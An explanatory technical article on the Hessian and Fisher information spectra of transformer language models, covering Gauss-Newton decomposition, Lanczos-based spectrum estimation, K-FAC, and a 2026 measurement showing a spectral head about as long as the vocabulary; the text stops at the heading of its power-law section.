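# Hessian and Fisher spectra measured in transformers and large language models

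## What are the Hessian and the Fisher matrix of a language model?

The Hessian of a language model is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss with respect to every pair of its parameters. The Fisher information matrix, a closely related matrix from statistics, measures how strongly a small change in the parameters changes the model's predictions. Both have one row and one column per parameter, and the spectrum of either matrix is its full set of eigenvalues. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) lists optimization, pruning, merging models and tracing outputs back to training data among the uses of such matrices. Statisticians are also interested in them because the directions in which the loss does not curve are relevant to a model's effective complexity.

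### Loss and curvature

A language model takes a stretch of text, the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It first computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). The cross-entropy loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss L(θ) is the average over all positions in the data, and the parameter vector θ lists all the numbers that training adjusts. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 168 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The Hessian of its loss has about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ entries, too many to write out, so researchers measure it by multiplying it by vectors.

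An eigenvalue of the Hessian H measures how sharply the loss curves along the matching eigenvector. If θ moves a short distance t along a direction v of length one, the loss changes by t times the slope along v, plus ½t²·vᵀHv, plus smaller terms. If v is an eigenvector of H, then vᵀHv is its eigenvalue λ. For a step of 0.1, the curvature term adds 0.5 to the loss if the eigenvalue is 100, and 0.00005 if it is 0.01. The loss curves upward along v if the eigenvalue is positive and downward if it is negative. If the eigenvalue is near zero, the loss is close to a straight line along v, and at a minimum the parameters can move along v with almost no change in the loss. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025), a paper on biological systems near their optimum, compares the eigenvalues to the stiffness of springs that hold the parameters in place. The comparison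 also applies to language models, with small eigenvalues as soft springs. An eigenvector usually mixes many parameters, so a soft direction seldom corresponds to a single useless weight.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the remainder

The loss depends on the parameters only through the logits, and the chain rule splits the Hessian accordingly. Write J for the matrix of first derivatives of the logits, with one row per token and one column per parameter, and y for the vector with a 1 at the true next token and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, so the gradient at one position is Jᵀ(p − y). Differentiating again, the product rule gives two terms, because both J and p depend on θ:

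H = average of JᵀSJ + average of Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) ∇²zⱼ, with S = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

S is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, and ∇²zⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of one logit with respect to the parameters. The first average is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. It is also the Hessian we would get if we replaced the model with its linear approximation around the current θ, since a linear function has no second derivatives and the second average would be zero. S has no negative eigenvalues, so G has none either, and any negative curvature in H comes from the second average.

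A model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates both terms. Let its output be ab and its loss be ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 the first derivatives of the output vanish, so G is zero, but the Hessian has eigenvalues +1 and −1. The Gauss-Newton matrix therefore misses both positive and negative curvature here. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) makes the general point that G is not an upper bound on H. At a = b = 1 the fit is perfect, so the two matrices agree, and their eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising a and lowering b by equal amounts, which leaves the product unchanged to first order.

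*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between G and H by a quantity that shrinks with the prediction errors p − y and reaches zero when the model fits every example perfectly. A language model can't do this, because the same prefix often has several reasonable continuations. But if the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of next tokens, p − y would average to zero over the continuations of each prefix, and G would equal H in the limit of unlimited data. Real models fall short of this, and Meterez and colleagues find negative eigenvalues in the Hessian of their transformer.

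Many methods use G anyway. Influence functions, which estimate how much a training example contributed to a model's behavior, need to invert a curvature matrix. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of such methods, the Hessian is intractable and may have negative eigenvalues, so they usually substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the starting point for K-FAC, a standard approximation.

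### Why the Fisher matrix is the same thing

The Fisher matrix, F, uses next tokens drawn at random from the model's own probabilities instead of the true next tokens in the data. For each prefix in the data and each token drawn to follow it, we compute the gradient of the token's log-probability and multiply the gradient by its own transpose. F is the average of these products over draws and prefixes.

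For softmax cross-entropy, F = G. With a sampled token ŷ, written as a vector with a single 1, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(p − ŷ). The gradient of the log-probability differs only in sign, which cancels in the outer product. The average outer product at one prefix is therefore Jᵀ E[(p − ŷ)(p − ŷ)ᵀ] J. Since ŷ has mean p, the expectation is the covariance matrix of ŷ, diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is S. So F is the average of JᵀSJ over prefixes, which is the Gauss-Newton matrix G. As Martens stresses, the equality holds only if the softmax counts as part of the loss. Treating it as the last layer of the network gives a different Gauss-Newton matrix.

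Because G equals the Fisher matrix F, it also describes how the model's predictions change with its parameters. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. When the parameters change by a small amount d, the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions is approximately ½dᵀFd. The Fisher matrix therefore measures how far the predictions move, whether or not they were good, while the Hessian measures how the loss on the data curves.

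For a language model, the Fisher matrix also depends on how much of the text is sampled from the model. The definition above samples only the next token and takes the prefix from real text. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) samples the whole response, which suits reinforcement learning, and then splits the resulting Fisher matrix into contributions from single tokens. The two versions average over different prefixes and can have different spectra.

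### A vocabulary of three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the parameters are the logits, then J is the identity and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. The rows of F are (0.21, −0.14, −0.07), (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) and (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09).

The eigenvalues are about 0.334, 0.126 and 0. The direction with the largest eigenvalue raises the first logit and lowers the other two, mainly the second, so it mainly shifts probability between the two most probable tokens. The direction with eigenvalue 0.126 mostly shifts probability between the third token and the other two. Because the third token is improbable, a step of the same size in this direction changes the predictions less. The direction (1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0 because adding a constant to all three logits multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels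 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each row of F therefore sums to zero.

This zero also appears in a full-sized model. The last matrix of a transformer computes each logit by multiplying one row by the model's final vector, so adding the same vector to every row adds the same constant to every logit. In the model of Meterez and colleagues, these vectors have 1,024 entries, so there are 1,024 independent directions with zero curvature in both the Hessian and the Fisher matrix. More generally, *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* explains that a parameter contributes to the Fisher matrix only to the extent that changing it moves the logits of possible next tokens by different amounts.

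### The empirical Fisher

Many papers instead compute the empirical Fisher, which uses the true next token in place of a sampled one. In the example, if the true next token is the first, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and its outer product has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 0.14. If it is the third, that eigenvalue is 1.34, although the Fisher matrix is the same in both cases.

The average of the three possible outer products, weighted by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, is exactly F. The empirical Fisher therefore approaches the Fisher matrix if there are enough data and they follow the model's probabilities. Kunstner and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold in practice. In their logistic regression examples, the models with the wrong form had empirical Fisher matrices far from the true ones, even though they classified at least 85% of cases correctly, against 73% for the model with the right form.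 The empirical Fisher also fails when a model fits the data perfectly, because every gradient is then zero and the empirical Fisher vanishes, while the curvature generally does not. This is less likely to happen to a language model that sees each text only once than to a classifier that has memorized its training set, though the language model's probabilities may still be inaccurate.

The empirical Fisher also has limited rank, which matters when counting zero eigenvalues. Each position in the text adds at most one to its rank, but can add as much as the vocabulary size minus one to the rank of the Fisher matrix. With 10 million tokens of text and 168 million parameters, at least 94% of the empirical Fisher's eigenvalues must therefore be zero, whatever the model has learned. The Fisher matrix has no such limit at that sample size. Sampling one token per position from the model gives an unbiased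 estimate of it, with no more computation than the empirical Fisher needs.

The term "empirical Fisher" can mislead readers of older papers. Kunstner and colleagues note that authors closer to statistics use it for the matrix with real inputs and sampled labels, which machine learning researchers call the Fisher.

### The parameter blocks of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose parameters fall into blocks with different functions. The embedding maps each input token to a vector. Each layer then updates the vector at every position, first with attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then with an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. In attention, the query matrix computes a vector at the current position, and the key matrix computes one at each position that attention can draw on. The better the two vectors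 match, the more weight that position gets. The value matrix computes the vectors that are mixed using these weights, and the output projection maps the mixture back into the vector being updated. The MLP's up matrix maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, and its down matrix maps the neurons' activity back. After the model scales a vector to a standard size, normalization parameters rescale its coordinates. The unembedding turns the final vector into logits.

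The spectrum of a block is the spectrum of the part of the Hessian in which both derivatives are with respect to that block's parameters. It describes the curvature when only those parameters move, so it can miss flat directions that involve parameters in other blocks. In the toy model at a = b = 1, each parameter has curvature 1 on its own, and the direction with zero curvature changes both. The value matrix and output projection of an attention head are related in the same way. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that these two matrices affect the head's output only through their product, so many pairs of matrices implement the same head.

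### The preconditioned Hessian

Eigenvalues also depend on the units of each parameter, and the optimizer effectively sets those units. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average ν of each parameter's squared gradient and divides that parameter's step by √ν + ε, where ε is a tiny constant. The preconditioned Hessian is P⁻¹H, where P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors. It is generally not symmetric, but its eigenvalues are real because they equal those of the symmetric matrix P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2). For example, if two parameters that don't interact have curvatures 100 and 1 and divisors 50 and 1, their preconditioned curvatures are 2 and 1.

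Training stability depends on the eigenvalues of H under plain gradient descent and on those of P⁻¹H under Adam. Rescaling changes the size of the eigenvalues, often by a lot, but it cannot change how many are positive, negative or exactly zero. Meterez and colleagues also build fixed per-layer learning-rate multipliers into both matrices, so even their "raw" spectra are rescaled.

### Why statisticians care about the zeros

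Classical statistical theory assumes that the Fisher matrix is invertible, because its inverse gives the spread of the fitted parameters around their true values when data are plentiful. If even one eigenvalue is zero, the matrix has no inverse and the model is singular. Twice the learning coefficient must then replace the number of parameters in the Bayesian information criterion, a classical score for comparing models. The learning coefficient measures how degenerate the loss is.

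## How can a spectrum be measured when the matrix is too large to store?

At four bytes per entry, the Hessian of the 168-million-parameter transformer that Meterez and colleagues trained would fill about 113 million gigabytes. Standard methods for finding all the eigenvalues also take time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, so they are too slow even for much smaller models. However, a program can multiply the Hessian by a vector without forming the matrix, and this takes only a few times as long as computing a gradient. The Lanczos algorithm uses repeated products of this kind to estimate the whole spectrum.

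### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

If the parameters move a short distance r along a direction v, the gradient changes by about r·Hv. So Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v. The simplest way to estimate it is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and divide the difference by the distance between them. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, explains what goes wrong. If r is large, higher-order terms spoil the estimate. If r is small, the computer subtracts two nearly identical vectors and loses precision. (Finite differences are still useful for models split across many processors, and Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, rely on them.)

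Pearlmutter instead differentiates the gradient computation itself. This computation is a long sequence of additions, multiplications and simple functions, and calculus gives the derivative of each step with respect to r. The differentiated program computes each intermediate result together with its rate of change as the parameters move along v, so it outputs both the gradient and Hv, exact up to rounding.

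For example, the two-parameter model with loss ½(ab − 1)² has gradient ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). If we start at a = b = 1 and move by r(1, 1), both entries of the gradient become (2r + r²)(1 + r), whose derivative at r = 0 is 2. So H(1, 1) = (2, 2), which confirms the eigenvalue 2. If we move by r(1, −1) instead, ab − 1 equals −r², so the gradient's derivative at r = 0 is zero, which confirms the zero eigenvalue.

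Automatic differentiation software now does this for any model. It can also compute the same Hessian-vector product by taking the gradient of the scalar vᵀ∇L with v held fixed. For the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀSJ, the software computes Jv in a forward pass, multiplies it by S, and then multiplies the result by Jᵀ in a backward pass. To measure one parameter block, we set the entries of v outside the block to zero and keep only the block's entries of the product.

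In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients. A benchmark published by ICLR Blogposts found that it took the equivalent of two to three gradients in JAX for an image classifier and two transformers, including the language model BERT. In PyTorch, the transformers needed four to five, perhaps because the benchmark could not use PyTorch's compiler.

Meterez and colleagues averaged each product over 10 million tokens and computed 1,200 products per run. Each run therefore processed 12 billion tokens, compared with 3 billion in training. If a product takes as much computation as two to four gradients, measuring one spectrum at one checkpoint would take roughly 8 to 16 times as much computation as training the model. Averaging over 10 million tokens was enough, because the spectrum was almost the same with 100 million.

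### The Lanczos recurrence

The Lanczos algorithm uses m Hessian-vector products to build an m × m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H. The number m is the Lanczos depth. The algorithm starts from a vector q₁ of length one and computes Hq₁. The number α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁ is the curvature along q₁. Subtracting α₁q₁ from Hq₁ leaves a vector perpendicular to q₁. Its length is β₁, and dividing by that length gives the next vector, q₂. Every later step follows the same pattern:

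βⱼqⱼ₊₁ = Hqⱼ − αⱼqⱼ − βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁, with αⱼ = qⱼᵀHqⱼ.

Subtracting two terms is enough to make the new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones because H is symmetric, as *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (Chen, 2024) explains. For any earlier vector qᵢ with i less than j − 1, the overlap of qᵢ with Hqⱼ equals the overlap of Hqᵢ with qⱼ. Hqᵢ is a combination of q₁ to qᵢ₊₁, which are all perpendicular to qⱼ, so the overlap is zero and no qᵢ term needs to be subtracted.

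The numbers α₁ to αₘ go on the diagonal of a small matrix T, and β₁ to βₘ₋₁ go just above and below it. All other entries are zero, so T is tridiagonal. T describes how H acts within the space that q₁ to qₘ span, and a computer can find its eigenvalues, called the Ritz values, almost instantly. Each Ritz value has a weight, the square of the first entry of the matching eigenvector of T. The weights add up to one.

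Multiplying a Ritz value's weight by the number of parameters estimates how many eigenvalues of H that Ritz value represents. Suppose H has four eigenvalues, 10, 1, 1 and 0, and q₁ has equal components along the four eigenvectors. Two steps give α₁ = 3, β₁ ≈ 4.06 and α₂ ≈ 7.55. The Ritz values of this 2 × 2 matrix are about 9.93 and 0.62, with weights 0.256 and 0.744. Multiplying the weights by four gives 1.02 and 2.98. After two products with H, the estimate is therefore one eigenvalue near 9.9 and three near 0.6, while the true spectrum has one at 10 and three that average 0.67. A third step would give the exact answer, because H has only three distinct eigenvalues.

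In a real model, m is far smaller than the number of distinct eigenvalues, so each Ritz value in the tail represents a large group of them. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) cites the classical result that the weighted Ritz values still reproduce the average of any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 over the weighted eigenvalues of H. No other choice of m points and weights can guarantee a higher degree.

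### Why the starting vector is random

The method estimates a spectrum in which each eigenvalue is weighted by the squared component of q₁ along its eigenvector. If q₁ points in a uniformly random direction, each squared component averages 1/n, where n is the number of parameters, so the weighted spectrum equals the true one on average. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature runs Lanczos from one or more random vectors, called probes, and averages the results.

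*Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru, 2021) derives the exact distribution of the noise in a single probe. The total weight that the probe's random vector gives to k of the n eigenvalues follows a Beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (n − k)/2. When k is much smaller than n, the typical relative error in this weight is about √(2/k), which is 14% for a group of 100 eigenvalues and 0.14% for a group of a million.

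This is why one probe can be enough far into the tail, where each Ritz value represents a very large group of eigenvalues. For a single eigenvalue in the head, the weight is almost entirely noise. But the largest Ritz values converge quickly to the largest eigenvalues, and if these are well separated, we can count them without using the weights. Meterez and colleagues found that depth limited their accuracy much more than the number of probes did, so they used their compute for one deep run per matrix.

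### Depth and resolution

As a rule of thumb, a run of depth m resolves eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m², where λ₁ is the largest. A depth of 10 therefore reaches eigenvalues about 100 times smaller than the largest, while a depth of 1,200 reaches those about 1.4 million times smaller. According to Meterez and colleagues, earlier measurements on large language models used depths of about 10 to 20, which would be too shallow to separate eigenvalues below roughly 0.25% to 1% of the largest. Those runs can still give a good estimate of sharpness, but they can't show whether the tail follows a power law or how many eigenvalues are nearly zero.

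The square comes from a limit on how steep a bounded polynomial can be. Every vector that Lanczos can build is a polynomial in H applied to the starting vector. To tell a small eigenvalue apart from zero, we need a polynomial that takes clearly different values at the two points but stays between −1 and 1 everywhere from 0 to λ₁. The steepest such polynomial of degree m has slope 2m²/λ₁ at the end of the range, so it needs a distance of order λ₁/m² to change noticeably.

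This argument works for the Gauss-Newton matrix, whose eigenvalues start at zero. The Hessian also has negative eigenvalues, so zero lies inside its range, where polynomials of this kind can't be as steep. Meterez and colleagues found larger errors for the Hessian, and estimate that the negative eigenvalues in effect halve the depth. The effect would be considerably larger in the worst case, with eigenvalues filling the whole range from −λ₁ to λ₁. The same argument would then give a limit near λ₁/m, which is only 1,200 times smaller than λ₁ at the depth they used.

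Some published accuracy bounds barely constrain the small eigenvalues in the tail. Chen and colleagues prove that about 12/t steps are enough to bring the average error in the eigenvalues below a fraction t of the spectrum's full width, or about 1,200 steps for t = 1%. But an estimate that set every eigenvalue smaller in magnitude than 1% of the width to zero would also satisfy the bound.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared their estimate with the exact spectrum of a network with 15,910 parameters. With a depth of 90 and ten probes, the two densities closely matched, with a total difference of about 0.0012. But they had first smoothed both densities with a bell curve about 0.003 wide. Large outliers can still be located after this smoothing, but eigenvalues of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ look the same.

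### Gauss-Radau bounds

We can also compute how much uncertainty the limited depth leaves. For any chosen value λ, Gauss-Radau quadrature gives a lower and an upper bound on the number of eigenvalues above λ. It adds one row and one column to T. The new off-diagonal entry is βₘ, which the run has already produced, and the new diagonal entry is

γ = λ + βₘ² eᵀ(T − λI)⁻¹e,

where e is the vector with a 1 in its last place and 0 elsewhere. This choice makes λ itself an eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix. The total weight of the Ritz values above λ, multiplied by n, is the lower bound. Adding the weight of λ gives the upper bound.

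In the example with eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 0, two steps give bounds of 0.97 and 1.09 on the number of eigenvalues above λ = 5. The true number is one. Repeating the calculation over a grid of values of λ produces an error band around the whole spectrum and requires no additional Hessian-vector products. Meterez and colleagues draw such bands, and the width of the bands agrees with the λ₁/m² rule.

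The bands cover only the error from stopping after m steps. They bound the spectrum as weighted by the particular starting vector, so they exclude the noise from choosing that vector. They also exclude rounding errors and the effect of using a limited sample of text. Meterez and colleagues therefore also ran the method on artificial matrices with known spectra, including two power laws. The estimates matched the true eigenvalues closely, even deep in the tail.

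### Ghost eigenvalues

In exact arithmetic the Lanczos vectors are perpendicular to one another, but on a real computer they gradually stop being so. *A simple stability analysis of the Lanczos algorithm in finite precision arithmetic* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof of Chris Paige's classical theorem that this happens just as a Ritz value converges to an eigenvalue of H. Once the algorithm has found the largest eigenvalue, later vectors should have no component along its eigenvector. Rounding errors put a tiny component back, repeated multiplication by H amplifies it, and eventually a second copy of the eigenvalue appears, called a ghost eigenvalue.

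Ghosts leave the estimated density about right, though they would make a count of distinct Ritz values wrong. Anne Greenbaum proved that the matrix T from an inexact run is also the result of an exact run on a larger matrix, whose eigenvalues lie in small intervals around those of H. The total weight in each interval stays close to its correct value, so a ghost shares the weight of the original eigenvalue rather than adding to it.

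The estimate of the tail is more easily damaged, because a step that produces another copy of a large eigenvalue does not improve the resolution near zero. Meterez and colleagues found that the plain recurrence quickly lost accuracy at a depth of around 100, whatever the numerical precision. They therefore reorthogonalized twice per step, keeping all the earlier vectors and subtracting from each new vector any component along them. This required about 750 gigabytes of memory for one checkpoint, whereas the plain recurrence needs only the last few vectors. Storing the vectors in 16-bit precision reduced accuracy, but 64-bit was no better than 32-bit.

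### The trace

If a Lanczos run with many steps takes too much compute, a few matrix-vector products can still give an estimate of the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Hutchinson's estimator draws a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1, computes vᵀHv, and averages the result over draws. The terms that involve two different parameters average to zero, and the rest add up to the sum of H's diagonal entries, which equals the trace. A single Lanczos step does nearly the same calculation, and multiplying its α₁ by the number of parameters also estimates the trace. In the example above, this gives 3 × 4 = 12, the sum of the eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 0.

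Dividing the trace by the largest eigenvalue gives the effective rank, here 1.2. The trace alone does not show the shape of the spectrum, since four eigenvalues of 3 would also add up to 12. In the Hessian, negative eigenvalues also cancel positive ones, so a small trace need not mean low curvature.

### The diagonal

Computing the diagonal of the Fisher matrix requires only gradients. Each entry is the average square of one gradient entry, with next tokens sampled from the model. We can square each entry of the summed gradient of a whole batch instead of computing a separate gradient for each token. This works because the gradient for a sampled token averages to zero at every prefix, so the cross terms between tokens cancel on average if the draws are independent. It fails with the true next tokens, whose gradients need not average to zero.

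Some random estimators approximate the diagonal of the Hessian itself with about as much computation as a gradient. *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature (2012)* reports very accurate results from one such method on neural networks.

The diagonal entries add up to the trace, but they are generally not the eigenvalues. In the two-parameter model at a = b = 1, both entries are 1, so the diagonal approximation underestimates the sharpness and misses the flat direction. In 1993, Pearlmutter doubted that the approximation was good in general and expected the diagonal to matter less as networks grew.

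### K-FAC

K-FAC keeps some of the interactions between parameters in the same layer. Consider a layer that multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W. If g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product gaᵀ. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is then the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ), where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

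average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ B, with A = average of aaᵀ and B = average of ggᵀ.

The eigenvalues of A ⊗ B are the products of each eigenvalue of A with each eigenvalue of B. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the exact block has about 1.1 × 10¹² entries, while A and B together have about 2.1 million. The 1,024 eigenvalues of A and the 1,024 eigenvalues of B are therefore enough to compute all 1,048,576 eigenvalues of the approximate block, including those deep in the tail that Lanczos can't reach.

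The approximation is exact if aaᵀ and ggᵀ are uncorrelated, but it can be badly wrong if they are not. Suppose that a and g both equal (1, 0) half the time and both equal (0, 1) the other half. The exact block has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0. A and B are both half the identity matrix, so K-FAC gives four eigenvalues of ¼, which preserves the trace but loses the two zero eigenvalues. In a transformer, the prediction at one position also depends on the layer's outputs at many earlier positions. The gradient is then a sum of outer products, and K-FAC needs another assumption to handle the terms that link different positions.

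K-FAC also usually treats each layer separately, so it omits all curvature between layers. Because it approximates the Fisher matrix, it has no negative eigenvalues. These losses may be acceptable in an optimizer, which only has to produce a reasonable step, but they are more serious when counting flat directions, because a K-FAC spectrum can have a smooth tail where the exact matrix has zeros.

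## What does the best-resolved spectrum of a language model look like?

Until 2026, researchers knew the full spectrum of a language model only in outline. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Why Transformers Need Adam*, 2024) used stochastic Lanczos quadrature to compare the spectra of three transformers (GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, a smaller version with 11 million, and an image classifier) with those of two convolutional image networks. They wanted to explain why Adam trains transformers much better than stochastic gradient descent does, when the two optimizers do equally well on convolutional networks. The spectra were too similar to explain the difference. All five were roughly symmetric about zero at the start of training, and then most of the negative eigenvalues disappeared, leaving a bulk and some outliers.

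Splitting the Hessian into the Gauss-Newton matrix and a remainder suggests a reason for the symmetry. The remainder is proportional to the prediction errors, which are largest at the start. If the logits are linear in each weight matrix with the others held fixed, the remainder's diagonal entries are zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. The toy model at a = b = 0, for example, has eigenvalues +1 and −1. As training reduces the errors, the Gauss-Newton matrix would dominate. Transformers are not linear in this way, so the argument is only approximate.

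Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) proposed a power law for the whole spectrum. In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, they reported that the eigenvalues of well-trained networks, including language models, follow λₖ = λ₁k⁻ˢ, where k is the rank counted from the largest eigenvalue. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −s. If the density of eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−β), the number above λ is proportional to λ^(1−β), so s = 1/(β − 1). The fits in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) gave β close to 2, and therefore s close to 1. Tang and colleagues interpret the power law with a maximum-entropy argument, but Calvo (2026) points out in *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* that they do not explain the values of s.

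They also claim that the power-law structure of a language model's Hessian can effectively predict generalization during training, while sharpness measures, which often work for convolutional networks, become "nearly useless". Tang and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract on the website of ByteDance's research group, where they write that the prediction often works "in some occasions" and that sharpness measures "largely fail".

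### The 2026 experiment

Meterez and colleagues measured spectra in enough detail to check for a power law. They trained a 12-layer transformer with Adam on 3 billion tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text. About 150 million of the model's 168 million parameters are in the layers, and the rest are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. They chose a vocabulary of only 8,192 tokens to keep those two matrices at 10% of the parameters, as in many larger models. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the matrices would have made up 40%.

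They trained the model with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, using the best learning rate they found for each batch size, and saved checkpoints after 10%, 50% and 100% of training. At each of the nine checkpoints, they measured the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian, both raw and preconditioned. This gave 36 spectra, each computed from 1,200 matrix-vector products over 10 million tokens. They repeated the measurements with the gradient as the starting vector to measure how the gradient divides among the eigenvectors.

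These spectra describe the loss only near a checkpoint. To test how far the optimizer can move before they become outdated, Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation that uses the Gauss-Newton matrix for the curvature. They continued training on the approximation for another 10% of the token budget and evaluated the resulting parameters on the true loss. At batch size 64, the decrease in loss stayed within 10% of the true decrease for 8.4% of the budget when they started from the 90% checkpoint, and for 5.2% from the 80% checkpoint. From the 50% checkpoint, the approximation failed almost at once. A late spectrum therefore describes much more of the training around it than an early one does. These results are for a cosine learning rate schedule, and the approximation was much worse when the rate stayed constant.

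### A head as long as the vocabulary

At batch sizes 1 and 64, the spectrum has a clear break at around rank 8,192, the size of the vocabulary. The eigenvalues before the break form the head, which contains only about one in 20,000 of all eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors lie mostly in the unembedding, although it has just 5% of the parameters.

A run of 1,200 steps can't separate 8,000 eigenvalues, so the number of eigenvalues in the head has to be estimated from the weights of the Ritz values. The estimate is accurate enough here because the random starting vector adds an error of only about 1.6% for a group of that size.

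Meterez and colleagues connect the head of the spectrum to neural collapse, a pattern in image classifiers near the end of training in which the network's final vectors for images in the same class become nearly identical. Earlier studies of classifiers found about as many outlier eigenvalues as classes. A language model classifies prefixes by their next token, so each token in its vocabulary is a class.

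A simplified calculation shows how collapse could produce one large eigenvalue per token. For a single prefix with final vector h, the unembedding's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is S ⊗ hhᵀ, with S = diag(p) − ppᵀ as before. Since hhᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, at most 8,191 of the block's 8.4 million eigenvalues are nonzero. Suppose that all prefixes followed by the same token share one final vector, and that the model is nearly certain of that token and spreads the remaining probability over many others. Then S has one leading eigenvalue for each group of prefixes. If the final vectors of different groups are also nearly perpendicular, averaging over the groups gives about one large eigenvalue per token.

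Language models are often uncertain about the next token, so the collapse can only be partial. The link to neural collapse is a hypothesis. The idea that vocabulary size sets the length of the spectrum's head is also a hypothesis, because every model in the experiment had the same vocabulary. If this second hypothesis is right, doubling the vocabulary size should double the length of the head.

The distinct head disappears at batch size 1,024, which Meterez and colleagues attribute to Adam's preconditioning. Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. When batches are small, the squared gradient is mostly sampling noise and is roughly proportional to the parameter's curvature. The divisor is then roughly proportional to the square root of the curvature, so curvatures of 100 and 1 become preconditioned curvatures in the ratio 10 to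 1. When batches are very large, most of the noise averages out, and the gradient is roughly the curvature times the distance from the minimum. If the distances are similar, the divisor is roughly proportional to the curvature itself, and the ratio becomes 1 to 1.

In this account, Adam flattens the head of the spectrum completely at large batch sizes and only partly at small ones. The account requires the head's eigenvectors to line up with individual parameters, because Adam rescales each parameter separately. Meterez and colleagues argue that neural collapse would cause this alignment.

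### Token probabilities and the head

The size of the vocabulary might explain how many eigenvalues are in the head, but not how large they are. Their size probably depends on the tokens' probabilities, because S has larger entries for more probable tokens (except when the model is almost certain of one). *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) provides evidence for this from a related matrix, the output Fisher metric, which measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the activations (the vectors the model computes from a prefix) change slightly.

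At the final vector, the output Fisher metric is WᵀSW, where W is the unembedding matrix. It contains the same S as the unembedding's block, S ⊗ hhᵀ, but its eigenvectors are directions in activation space rather than parameter space, so in the model of Meterez and colleagues it would have only 1,024 rows and columns. Each prefix also has its own output Fisher metric, whereas the Gauss-Newton matrix averages over all prefixes.

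WᵀSW is the covariance matrix of the rows of W when we draw a token from the model's probabilities. We can write it as a sum with one term per token:

WᵀSW = Σₐ pₐ(wₐ − w̄)(wₐ − w̄)ᵀ,

where wₐ is the row for token a and w̄ is the average row, weighted by probability. If the vectors wₐ − w̄ were perpendicular to one another, every token would contribute one eigenvalue, its probability times the squared length of its vector. Picozzi standardizes the rows, computes these products, sorts them, and uses the result to predict the spectrum.

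In the example with token probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and with W as the identity, the predicted eigenvalues are the products 0.228, 0.134 and 0.098, while the true eigenvalues are 0.334, 0.126 and 0. Both sets add up to 0.46, but the individual values differ because the three vectors lie in a plane, so they can't all be perpendicular.

The prediction works much better in real models, which have far more dimensions. Picozzi found that, in nine models from five families, the prediction was typically off by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.23 for the eigenvalues at ranks 8 to 32. Shuffling the predicted values among the ranks made the error 14 to 26 times larger. Between ranks 2 and 80, the eigenvalues fell roughly as one over their rank in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

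Token probabilities therefore largely determine the leading eigenvalues of the output Fisher metric. We can reasonably expect the same for the head of the Gauss-Newton spectrum, because both share S, but this is an inference. Picozzi's results cover a few dozen eigenvalues for one prefix at a time, while the head contains about 8,000 eigenvalues and also depends on how the final vectors vary across prefixes.

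### The power-law tail

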